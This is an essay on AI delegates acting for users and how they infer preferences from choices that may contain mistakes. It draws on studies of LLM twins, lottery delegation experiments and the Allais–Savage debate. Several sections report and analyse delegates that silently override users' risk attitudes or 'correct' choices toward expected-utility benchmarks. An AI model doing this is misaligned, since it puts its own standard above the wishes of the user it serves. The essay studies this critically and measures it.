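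Thinking modes can also make a simulation's steps look more lifelike without making its results lifelike. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes a "solver", which looks for the best move, from a "sampler", which reproduces the range of things people might do. In its experiments, groups of five simulated parties negotiated a regulation, and an authority decided whatever they left unresolved. Without a structured record of the talks, they reached agreement in 1 of 180 runs with reasoning off and 0 of 135 with it on. In one scenario, reasoning led DeepSeek's agents to make varied moves and frequent concessions, yet all 15 runs ended without agreement. The study had no human negotiators for comparison and no payoffs, so it doesn't show that the agents were too rational.

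Making answers more random, another obvious remedy if models are too consistent, did not help Peng and colleagues' twins. The least random setting worked best, with a correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.20 at the usual setting. The mistakes that extra randomness adds are not the ones the particular person makes.

### The right number of biased twins

A delegate acts for one person, so restoring the right amount of bias in the group isn't enough.

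Suppose that 30 of 100 users show a certain bias and none of the 100 twins do, so 30 twins are wrong. Someone then calibrates the panel by making 30 twins, chosen at random, show the bias. On average, only 9 of those twins will belong to biased users. The other 21 biased users will still have unbiased twins, and 21 unbiased users will now have biased ones. The panel's total now matches the users', but the average number of wrong twins has risen from 30 to 42.

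Real twins do somewhat better than chance. If r is the correlation between having the bias and having a biased twin, the expected number of errors is 42 × (1 − r):

| | Biased twins | Users with the wrong twin |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 30 |
| Calibrated, r = 0 | 30 | 42 |
| Calibrated, r = 0.2 | 30 | about 34 |
| Calibrated, r = 1 | 30 | 0 |

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 for their twins. Calibration would reduce errors only if the correlation exceeded about 0.29, roughly the highest that their statistical model achieved. At 0.2, delegates built on the calibrated twins would misjudge about 34 users instead of 30, and about 17 of those 34 would get delegates with a bias that they themselves don't have.

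## What does such a model learn from a person's choices, and what does it then choose for them?

The most obvious evidence about a user is her past choices. Some of them were probably mistakes, but the record doesn't show which. A delegate that assumes its user is rational may treat a mistake as a preference and apply it to other decisions. Or it may dismiss the choice as a slip and override it next time, even if she would choose the same way again.

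### A mistake recorded as a taste

Suppose a woman takes a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100 because she misheard the odds as 30%. The gamble she heard was worth $30 on average, so she would have taken the $40 even if she cared only about expected value. But a delegate that uses the real odds interprets her choice as giving up $10 on average for certainty, and infers that she dislikes risk.

To say how much, the delegate needs a formula for utility. A common one is u(x) = x^(1−g), where g measures risk aversion. Someone with g = 0 maximizes expected value, and g = 0.5 gives the square root used in earlier examples. Taking the $40 makes sense if

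40^(1−g) > 0.5 × 100^(1−g),

which holds when g is above about 0.24. With the odds she heard, the 0.5 becomes 0.3, and the condition holds for any g above −0.31. Her choice was therefore compatible with indifference to risk, and even with a mild liking for it.

Suppose the delegate settles on g = 0.5 and also manages $10,000 of her savings. It can put the money in an account that will hold $10,300 after a year, or in a fund that is equally likely to end at $14,000 or $7,000. The fund is worth $10,500 on average, but at g = 0.5 it is only as good as a sure $10,200, so the delegate picks the account. If she is really indifferent to risk, the misheard number costs her $200 on average.

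A sensible delegate wouldn't rely on one choice, and it might give a $40 bet little weight as evidence about savings. More choices would reduce the effect of a single slip, but they won't help if she makes the same mistake every time. Suppose she cares only about expected value but treats every 50% chance as 30%. She will then take a sure amount whenever it is more than 30% of the prize. Another woman, who understands the odds and has a g of about 0.42, will do the same, because 0.3^0.58 is about 0.5. A delegate couldn't tell the two women apart even from thousands of choices between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger one.

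A gamble with two prizes would distinguish the two women. If each is offered either a sure $50 or an even chance of $100 or $20, the one who mistakes 50% for 30% values the gamble at 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $20 = $44 and takes the $50. The risk-averse one values the gamble as much as a sure $54, so she gambles. A delegate can therefore sometimes use choices to distinguish a misunderstanding of the odds from a dislike of risk, though asking the user what she thought the odds were would be quicker. Choices are enough only if the delegate considers both explanations and the user happens to have faced a decision where the two explanations predict different choices.

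### What choices alone can't settle

This example illustrates a general limit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior π and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

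For any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. One that produces the behavior whatever the reward function is will do. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function, compatible with all her behavior, under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

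Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. That doesn't work here, because some absurd explanations are very simple:

- She values nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- She values exactly the actions she takes, and she chooses perfectly.
- She hates exactly the actions she takes, and she always chooses the worst one.

Each of these is little more than a description of her behavior, so hardly any explanation could be shorter. A realistic account has to add a great deal, such as why an arbitrary number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any account also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with both the values and the planner reversed. The woman who took the $40 might like money and dislike risk, or she might like money and have misheard. Simplicity doesn't rule out that she dislikes money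 and is bad at avoiding it.

The argument rests partly on a theorem that some planner fits any reward function, but also on a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments, that realistic accounts are more complex than absurd ones. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. And a practical delegate can dismiss absurd accounts, such as one in which its user hates money.

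People often agree about what someone else wants. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behavior alone. A language model may have absorbed many of these assumptions from human writing. That would explain why GPT-4o's inferences about preferences matched people's so closely in the candy experiment described earlier. But one of these assumptions, that people tend to choose what they like, also leads to mistaking a choice based on a misheard number for a preference.

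How much this matters depends on the delegate's job. If the user faces a familiar choice, a delegate that mirrors her can repeat what she did before, whatever her reason was. It needs the reason when the choice is new, as with the savings, or when its job is to judge what would be best for her.

#### Adding assumptions about mistakes

An observer can infer a person's preferences better if it knows which mistakes to look for. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and the pull of immediate rewards. In their model, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like only $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. When the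 30th day comes, she changes her mind and wants the $100.

The program observed a simulated person walking to lunch in a neighborhood with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. On one walk, she took the shortest route toward the cafe, passed a donut store and went in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. A model that allows only for random error has to treat part of this walk as a mistake. The program could also explain it as temptation: she preferred the cafe but didn't foresee how much she would want donuts once she was near the store.

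This changes what the program infers from a longer record. Given a record in which she chose donuts two times out of three, it assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe. A version without the temptation effect concluded that she preferred donuts. A delegate that copied her more frequent choice would order donuts, while one that accounted for temptation would, by a narrow margin, order from the cafe.

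The margin is narrow because three choices are little evidence, and the figure also depends on the program's initial assumption about the amount of random error. Several explanations often remain possible. The simulated person who took a long way round to the cafe may have been avoiding the donuts, or she may have headed for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The same problem arose with the misheard odds, where the false belief was about a number.

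Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain the walks, and the participants rated temptation highest. They had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, which favored that explanation. The ratings show that the program's reasoning seems natural to people, but not that it is correct, because a simulated walker has no lunch preferences beyond those the researchers gave her.

A drawback of this approach for anyone building a delegate is that a program can recognize only the mistakes its designers have described, and a typical user's record could contain dozens of kinds. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict her smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what she values.

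*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) has a more hopeful result for choices between two options when the facts are uncertain, such as whether to carry an umbrella when it might rain. An observer tries to learn how much worse one error, getting wet, is to the person than the other, carrying the umbrella for nothing. Under certain conditions, the observer can work this out exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This is easier when the situation is more uncertain. The observer learns little about how much someone minds getting wet if they take an umbrella when rain is almost certain, but a lot if they take one when the chance is 20%. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it restricts the kinds of decision and the ways of deciding badly.

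### Two ways to correct the same person

The common ratio pattern shows how a delegate can override a choice instead. A user takes $30 for sure over an 80% chance of $45, but later takes a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30. A delegate that explains her choices with u(x) = x^(1−g) has to treat at least one of them as a slip. It will take the sure $30 if

30^(1−g) > 0.8 × 45^(1−g),

which holds when g is above about 0.45. The cut-off for the second problem is the same, since both chances are a quarter of what they were.

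| | $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45 | 25% chance of $30, or 20% chance of $45 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | $30 | $45 |
| Delegate with g below 0.45 | $45 | $45 |
| Delegate with g above 0.45 | $30 | $30 |

Both delegates are consistent with expected utility, and each matches one of her two choices. But one makes her take more risk than she would have, and the other less. So we can't predict what a delegate will buy for its user just from knowing that it makes her more rational in this sense.

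The rest of her record determines which correction she gets. If she has taken $40 over a 50% chance of $100, her g is above 0.24, and both delegates are still possible. If she has also taken $28 over the same gamble, her g must be above about 0.45, and the delegate will choose the $30 both times. If she took the $28 only because she misheard the odds, the delegate has made both errors. It has recorded a mistake as a taste, then used that taste to override a choice she would have made again.

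The prize amounts also matter. Ellis and Huang fitted a nearly identical formula to each participant's choices. Most had a g between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.34 within that group. A delegate with this value would choose the $45 in both of the problems above. One of Ellis and Huang's pairs of problems has the same probabilities but prizes of $3 and $4, which lowers the cut-off to about 0.22. In that pair, the same delegate would choose the smaller prize both times. It would therefore push the user toward risk in one pair and away from it in the other.

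#### A formula that keeps both choices

The delegate could also use a formula that doesn't require a correction. In the theory of disappointment aversion, people give extra weight to outcomes that are worse than they expected. For a gamble with one prize and a probability p of winning it, the weight on the prize falls from p to

p / [1 + β(1 − p)],

where β measures how much the person dislikes disappointment. When β is 0, this is ordinary expected utility. A sure thing keeps its full weight, since it can't disappoint.

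Suppose someone has β = 0.9 and g = 0.2. The sure $30 is worth 15.2 units to her and the 80% chance of $45 is worth 14.2, so she takes the $30. In the second problem, the chance of $30 is worth 2.27 units and the chance of $45 is worth 2.44, so she takes the chance of $45. Both choices fit one stable set of preferences, so the delegate has no reason to override either one. Since her choices don't rule out this other explanation, the correction in the table came from the formula.

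### Can language models learn an unusual taste?

In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024, revised in April 2026 with newer models) devised a way to find out which formula a language model uses, if it uses one at all. They simulated choosers whose g and β they had set. Each chooser divided a budget between two assets that were equally likely to pay off but had different prices. The researchers showed a language model 1, 5, 25 or 125 of these choices and asked it to recommend how to divide 25 new budgets. They then calculated the g and β that would have produced its recommendations.

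For a chooser with g = 0.45 and β = 0.1, GPT-5's implied g moved closer to the correct value as it saw more examples. Its implied β stayed around 0 even after 125 examples. GPT-5 had learned how cautious the chooser was but advised her as if she maximized expected utility.

This looks like correction by default, since the task was to match the chooser's preferences and GPT-5 left out the part that a textbook would leave out. The omission hardly mattered for this chooser, because with two equally likely outcomes, a β of 0.1 only shifts the weights from 50% each to about 48% and 52%. After five examples, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal ones on average.

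GPT-5 also had trouble with β at most other values, although it made some progress when disappointment aversion was extreme. Its errors weren't always in the direction of a textbook answer. For some disappointment-averse choosers with a low g, it split the budget about equally over a wide range of prices, which is more cautious than these choosers were. Given only one example, it copied the pattern so literally that it often put nearly everything into the more expensive asset. Since both assets were equally likely to pay, that is a bad choice whatever one's attitude to risk. With no examples, it maximized the expected return, so a very short record can replace GPT-5's rational starting point with crude imitation, at least on this task.

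Unlike GPT-5, Claude recovered both g and β over most of the range, while Gemini did best with strongly disappointment-averse choosers. Three standard machine-learning methods also recovered both, so the examples contained enough information and the problem was with GPT-5. Kim and colleagues base much of this comparison on how much the errors shrank between 5 and 125 examples. This measure favors methods that start badly, because a model that is nearly right after five examples has little room to improve. The implied β that stayed at 0 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the starting point.

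The simulated choosers made no random errors, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn a perfectly regular departure from expected utility. That should be easier than finding one among a real person's inconsistent choices. Kim and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with choices between money now and money later. They suspect that GPT would learn how patient someone is in the long run but miss their weakness for immediate rewards. A delegate built on such a model would be poor at predicting when its user will give in to a temptation, such as stopping for a donut.

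### Real choices, real money

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, by contrast, used the choices of 267 real people. Each set of 13 problems contained two easy ones, five hard ones and six designed to reveal two Allais-type patterns, the common ratio effect and the closely related common consequence effect. In the common consequence effect, people reverse their preference when an outcome shared by both options changes. The delegates ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which reasoned before choosing.

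| What the delegate knew about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |

Most of the accuracy came from predicting people in general, since the full record of a person's past choices added only 9 percentage points. Instructions added 6 points, and just two past choices did as well.

The instructions fell short mainly because people found it hard to describe their preferences. When an AI wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the delegate did about as well as one given the choices themselves. These results are averages, and individuals varied. Past choices worked better for about half of the participants, instructions worked better for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest.

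Ellis and Huang also fitted an expected-utility formula with two adjustable numbers, one for risk aversion and one for consistency, to each person's 13 choices. It predicted the next 13 with 75% accuracy, as well as a leading language model did. The delegate that had the past choices made the same choice as the formula 80% of the time. Its instructions were to "infer their preferences and make similar choices" and didn't mention expected utility.

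The delegates also had lower match rates for people who showed more Allais-type patterns, and the drop was steeper for the delegate given written instructions. In an earlier version of the paper, with 147 participants, the match rate fell by 2.2 percentage points per pattern for the delegate given past choices and by 4.4 for the one given instructions.

These results are consistent with correction by default. A delegate that turned its users into consistent maximizers of expected utility would agree closely with the formula, and it would have the lowest match rates for the people who fit the formula least. But Ellis and Huang didn't set out to measure correction, and the match rates may be lower because people with many patterns were choosing more erratically. The study counted a reversal in either direction as a pattern, so someone who tossed a coin for every answer would show each pattern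 half the time, and no delegate could predict those answers.

The most direct check would be to count how often the delegates showed the patterns themselves. The main paper doesn't report this, but the data should exist, because the delegates answered the same six problems as their users. If, for example, 40% of people and 10% of their delegates showed a common ratio effect, that would be strong evidence that the delegates were correcting it.

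The participants may also have chosen more rationally than usual because the screen displayed five statistics for each lottery, including its expected value. Without this help, people might depart further from the benchmark and give a delegate more to correct.

#### Choosing the delegate

Users can't be relied on to pick the delegate that suits them. Participants decided whether to give a delegate their past choices or their written instructions. Excluding ties, 56% picked the option that matched them better, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also overestimated how much the choice mattered.

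Giving a delegate both a user's instructions and her past choices creates a new problem, because the two often conflict. When they favored different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, even though past choices were the better guide on average. GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Claude's habit has some merit, because instructions are the only place where a user can say whether she wants a tendency kept or corrected. But this helps only if she knows she has the tendency, and someone who has never noticed that she pays extra for certainty is unlikely to mention it in her instructions.

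### Counting what the delegate changes

A better measure would separate the user's choices that meet a rational benchmark from those that depart from it. Suppose she makes 100 choices between two options and departs from the benchmark in 30. Her delegate keeps 12 of these departures and reverses the other 18. It also reverses 7 of the 70 choices that met the benchmark. It therefore matches 12 + 63 = 75 of her choices, a respectable rate, but has removed 60% of her departures.

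Another delegate could have the same match rate and a very different effect:

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Departures kept, out of 30 | 12 | 22 |
| Other choices changed, out of 70 | 7 | 17 |
| Match rate | 75% | 75% |
| Share of departures removed | 60% | 27% |
| Share of other choices changed | 10% | 24% |
| Delegate's own departures, out of 100 | 19 | 39 |

Delegate A's errors mostly move the user toward the benchmark. Delegate B makes errors at about the same rate whether or not her own choice meets the benchmark, and it departs from the benchmark more often than she does. Seeing this difference requires both the percentage of her departures that a delegate removes and the percentage of her other choices that it changes, because a delegate that chose at random would remove half of the departures too, but would also change half of the other choices.

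#### A rough estimate from the lottery experiment

Ellis and Huang's averages are enough for a rough version of this measure, with each person's fitted expected-utility formula as the benchmark. When there are only two options, the person, the delegate and the formula either all agree or leave exactly one of them alone. Let a be the share of choices on which all three agree. Adding up the three rates of agreement counts each of these choices three times and every other choice once:

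0.74 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 3a + (1 − a), so a = 0.645.

The person and the delegate agreed on 74% of choices, so on 0.74 − 0.645 = 9.5% they agreed with each other against the formula. People departed from the formula in 25% of choices altogether. The delegate therefore kept 9.5 out of 25 departures, or 38%. The same calculation works for the delegate with written instructions, which agreed with the formula 73% of the time:

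| | Past choices | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of departures removed | 62% | 54% |
| Share of other choices changed | 14% | 21% |

These figures could be off by a few points because the published rates are rounded. Even so, the delegate given the past choices was much more likely to change a choice that departed from the formula than one that fitted it. It resembles Delegate A in the invented example. The delegate given instructions was less accurate but removed fewer departures.

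The 62% is a share of all the departures from the formula, and these include more than biases. A formula fitted to 13 choices will often get a person's risk aversion slightly wrong, so some departures are errors in the formula. Others are slips that the person wouldn't repeat. A good forecaster should ignore such slips because nobody can predict them, so it would remove many departures even if it had no bias toward rationality. The delegate also introduced some departures of its own, so its overall agreement with the formula was only modestly higher, at 80% of choices compared with 75% for the people themselves.

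If the formula itself were used as a delegate, it would by definition remove 100% of people's departures from it, yet its match rate was as high as any in the experiment. A developer who compared candidates only by match rate could therefore pick the one that corrects its users most without noticing.

#### Separating habits from slips

Researchers could find out how much of the removal is correction by asking people the same questions twice. Suppose the user in the invented example repeats only 20 of her 30 departures the second time. Delegate A kept 12, so it removed 8 more than she dropped herself. If she had repeated only 12, the delegate would have removed as many as she dropped, and there would be little sign of correction. Researchers could also check whether the 12 departures the delegate kept are among those she repeated, since repeated departures are the most likely to reflect a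 habit or a taste.

The result will depend on the benchmark. A delegate that always took the $30 in the common ratio problems would make the user's choices consistent with expected utility theory, but it would add a departure from maximizing expected value. Researchers should therefore report the measure separately for each benchmark and say whether the changes made the user's choices riskier or safer.

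All of this requires the user's own choices, which a delegate's ordinary records don't include. A company could collect them by occasionally asking users to decide for themselves before they see the delegate's choice. In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang had participants make their own 13 choices without knowing that these would be compared with the delegates', so that they wouldn't try to choose as they had told the delegate to.

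## Which of the corrected choices were mistakes?

A delegate that reverses most of its user's departures from a benchmark may be preventing mistakes or overruling her wishes. One way to find out is to show people a rule that their choice breaks and see whether they change their choice or reject the rule. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this test in the 1950s, when his answer to a problem from Maurice Allais broke one of the axioms (basic rules) of his own theory.

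### Savage changes his answer

In May 1952, leading decision theorists met in Paris to discuss risk. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, recounts how Allais, on the fringes of the meeting, gave Savage one or more problems that led him to violate expected utility theory, which Savage was there to defend. Savage later discussed this version:

- Choose between $500,000 for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
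- Choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

He first preferred the sure $500,000 and then the 10% chance of $2.5 million. This is the common consequence effect, and no utility function fits both answers. To think it over, Savage imagined drawing one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 for sure | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
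| The gamble | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 11% chance of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 10% chance of $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because, in each problem, they pay the same whichever option he picks. The first 11 tickets are identical in the two problems, so his answers should match. He kept the sure $500,000 in the first problem and switched to the 11% chance of $500,000 in the second. In doing so, he wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error."

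The economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that the tickets could be numbered differently. If tickets 91 to 100 win the $2.5 million in the second problem, the chances are the same but the two problems no longer match. Mongin considers this a serious flaw in Savage's argument. The flaw seems less serious for someone who cares only about the chances, because she shouldn't mind which tickets win and can renumber them so that the problems match again.

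Allais argued that the axioms were at fault. Hardly anyone in Paris thought that real people obeyed expected utility theory, so the dispute was about what a rational person would do. For Allais, rationality required only a consistent ranking of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a preference for options with better chances at every level of winnings. Expected utility theory demands more. He argued that a very prudent person has a reason to take a guaranteed fortune, but that this reason disappears when both options will probably pay nothing. He also thought that chances can't be judged separately, because the value of an 11% chance of $500,000 depends on whether the other 89% pays $500,000 too or pays nothing.

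Savage found his error himself, by an argument he accepted. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) conclude that his reasoning doesn't support the view that behavioral scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. Nor does it support the view that a delegate can do this for its user, who may side with Allais.

### Letting other people reconsider

In 1968, the management scholar Kenneth MacCrimmon tried a similar problem on 38 business people. About 40% made the same choice Savage had first made. They then read written arguments for both sides and discussed them in an interview. This moved people toward the axiom, but an interviewer may persuade people without meaning to.

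Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices in their 1974 study, *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* After the first round, each of the 29 participants read an argument against their own answers. Those who had broken the axiom read Savage's argument, and those who had followed it read Allais's. They then chose again, and 17 of the 29 chose Allais's pattern. In another experiment, people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to prefer Allais's, but then mostly chose as Savage recommended.

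The first experiment was small and no money was at stake. Researchers in Germany have since repeated it with 147 people and real payments. Of the 60 people who had broken the axiom, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to Allais's pattern after reading Allais's argument. The share of people breaking the axiom stayed at about 41%. Violations were split about equally between the two directions in the first round, but 50 of the 61 in the second round fitted Allais's pattern.

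Many people will therefore accept a correction that brings their choice into line with the axiom, and many others will accept one that makes their choice violate it. If a delegate gives a user only the arguments for its own choice, her agreement is weak evidence that her first choice was a mistake.

### Wanting a rule and breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an experiment that comes closer to delegation. They count a choice that violates a rule as a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding both the rule and what she had chosen. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules from decision theory and asked, for each rule, whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or preferred to choose for themselves. The rules used colored circles to stand for unknown lotteries. One rule would choose A over C for anyone who had chosen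 A over B and B over C.

Participants then faced 33 lottery problems, many of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had wanted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

On average, about 85% of participants wanted each rule. Only 11% wanted its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to check that people weren't just agreeing to everything. But people who wanted a rule were no less likely to break it than people who didn't. The table shows what they did about the conflicts:

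| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same problem returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't let a third option change which of two you pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore any part that both options share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| If you prefer A to B, prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
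| Pick the option with better chances all round | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining few percent changed something but still broke the rule, or changed the choices and dropped the rule as well.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations of the rules are often mistakes by people's own standards. The evidence is strong for the first three rules but much weaker for the fifth, independence, which the common ratio pattern breaks. Even people who had asked to follow independence changed their choices to fit it in only a third of the cases where the two conflicted.

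Keeping a choice doesn't prove that someone stands by it. People left half of their conflicts with the last rule unresolved, even though it was the most popular rule and it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly accept worse chances. Many may not have understood the explanation, or may have been tired of revising.

A revised choice is also weak evidence that the original was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of independence online with 500 people. When people who had wanted to follow independence made choices that conflicted with it, they changed the choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures were 31% and 22% for the opposite rule, which tells someone who prefers A to B to take a chance of B over an equal chance of A. Few people can have a good reason to follow that rule, so confusion or a wish to comply probably explains some of the revisions. People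 with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were also about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while above-average scorers did both about equally often. If careful thought reliably led people to accept independence, one would expect the higher scorers to show the stronger tendency to change their choices.

A user who accepts the independence axiom can also repair a common ratio pattern by changing either of her two choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to show whether revised choices were safer or riskier than the originals. A delegate could therefore follow a rule she wants and still buy something she rejects.

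Reconsideration had clearer effects when Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*) showed 596 Cornell students which of their hypothetical retirement investments were inconsistent and let them choose again. The students' new choices fitted almost all the axioms of expected utility better than their original ones.

People may overcome the attraction effect just by taking more time to choose. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) found that the effect first grows and then shrinks as people revise their quick first choices. It fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when the two main products were equally good, in which case it leaves the buyer no worse off. A delegate that ignores decoys, as Peng and colleagues' twins did, may often choose what its user would have chosen with more time.

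### What makes a choice a mistake?

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose. If you buy apples and somebody tells you that you really prefer oranges, "that sounds crazy," Nielsen told Caltech. Calling a choice a mistake therefore requires evidence of what the person wants besides the choice itself.

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler treat a person's real preferences as the choices she would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control. By this standard, a choice is a mistake if she would have chosen differently under those conditions. The standard suits a delegate, which can look up facts, calculate quickly and resist temptation. However, the delegate still has to work out what the user would choose under those conditions. A model that expects careful people to follow expected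 value may assume that she would too.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that the improved user may not exist. They see no psychological basis for expecting a consistent set of preferences to remain once a person's psychological faults are removed. In their view, accounts like Sunstein and Thaler's assume that each person is a perfectly rational chooser inside a faulty psychology that distorts her decisions.

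Suppose a woman picks cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there instead. She could know every fact about both foods and reason perfectly, but that wouldn't determine how much weight she should give the craving she feels when the cake is in front of her. She might keep choosing differently in the two layouts without making any error of reasoning.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard that doesn't require an inner chooser. It judges a person's welfare by her actual choices and discards a choice only when there is evidence to distrust it. The main reason to discard a choice is that she misunderstood it, perhaps because she didn't know an option existed or what it would lead to. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) add in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* that wrongly discarding a sound choice is worse than missing a flawed one,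 because a discarded choice can become a reason to overrule someone. They also doubt that anyone could prove a person's goals wrong if she understood her options and chose the best one by her own criteria.

#### Three tests of the common ratio effect

Bernheim and colleagues tried three ways of detecting flawed choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. For the common ratio effect, the three tests disagreed:

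- **Misunderstanding.** The first test checked whether people understood the problem. It gave no reason to blame the effect on misunderstandings. But on problems without risk, where errors are easy to identify, the same test missed a substantial share of them.
- **Confidence.** The second test asked people how confident they were in their decisions. By this standard, the suspect choices were those that did *not* show the effect. But people often reported low confidence only because they weren't sure the gamble would pay off.
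- **Matching.** The third test used riskless problems that looked like the gambles. One way to build such a problem is to replace an 80% chance of $45 with a certain payment of 80% of $45. The common ratio pattern is plainly an error there, and some people still showed it, which suggests that it is an error with real gambles too. But some of them had mistaken the riskless problems for risky ones, and the pattern was much weaker among people who understood.

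Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the second and third tests, in their present form, can't reliably find errors that the first misses. A delegate that overrides the common ratio pattern therefore lacks good evidence that its user was confused.

### When a machine does the work

Some choices that look careless are a sensible use of limited effort. If comparing 40 phone plans would take three hours and save $30, someone who values her time at $20 an hour does well to pick a familiar plan, because the comparison would take $60 worth of her time. Bernheim and colleagues would call her choice improvable rather than mistaken, because somebody with a better way of deciding, or who could decide for many people at once, could do better.

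If a delegate can compare the plans in seconds, the three hours the user would need to compare them are no longer a reason to keep the familiar plan, and the user would probably welcome the switch.

But the delegate doesn't remove all the effort, because it has to know what she would have looked for, such as good reception at her mother's house. If explaining this and checking the result takes her two hours, she has again spent more than she saves.

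Some shortcuts also protect people from their own poor judgment. A man who never shops online after 10 p.m. may have adopted the rule because he doesn't trust himself to decide well late at night. If his delegate judges each late purchase on its merits, it defeats the purpose of the rule, even if it finds a bargain and the calculation takes little effort.

### Six choices a delegate might correct

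The theories lead to different verdicts on the choices that a delegate is likely to change:

| | Would she choose differently with full information and self-control? | Is there evidence that she misunderstood? | Is there an error if she has no inner rational chooser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | Yes, if the slip affected her choice | Yes | Yes, by her own reckoning |
| Unread default | Often | Yes | Yes, if she would have objected |
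| Sunk cost | Depends on her reason | Only if she thinks staying recovers the money | Depends on her reason |
| Common ratio pattern | Disputed | No good evidence | Not necessarily |
| Refusing a vaccine | Depends on her reason | Only if she has the risks wrong | Not necessarily |
| Spending now | Yes, if she lacked self-control | Usually not | Not necessarily |

An **arithmetic slip** is a mistake under all three theories. The woman who heard 50% as 30% would want to know the real odds, but she may still prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100 once she knows them. A delegate should therefore redo her decision with the right odds and her own attitude to risk. If it switches her to the gamble because the expected value is higher, it also overrides that attitude.

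With an **unread default**, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance, the buyer may not know that she made a choice. If so, her purchase isn't evidence of whether she wants insurance, and the delegate has to find that out some other way. Leaving the terms unread may also have been a sensible shortcut, but she no longer needs it once a machine can read them for her. Even fully informed buyers might not have a stable preference. In the green electricity experiment described earlier, some people kept the default even after reading about both options.

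Whether honoring a **sunk cost** is a mistake depends on the person's reason. A man who sits through a dull film because he thinks leaving would lose him the price of the ticket is mistaken, since the money is gone either way. Another man may know this and stay because he hates waste or likes to finish what he starts. The improved version of him that Sunstein and Thaler imagine could feel the same way, since neither information nor reasoning power removes such feelings. Both men stay, so a delegate can't tell from the choice alone which of them it is working for.

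The theories differ on whether the **common ratio pattern** is a mistake because they differ on whether a perfect reasoner would care about certainty for its own sake. Savage thought she wouldn't, and Allais thought she might. Few people changed their choices to fit independence, so a delegate has little basis for correcting the pattern unless the user asks for consistency. In that case, it should ask the user which choice to change.

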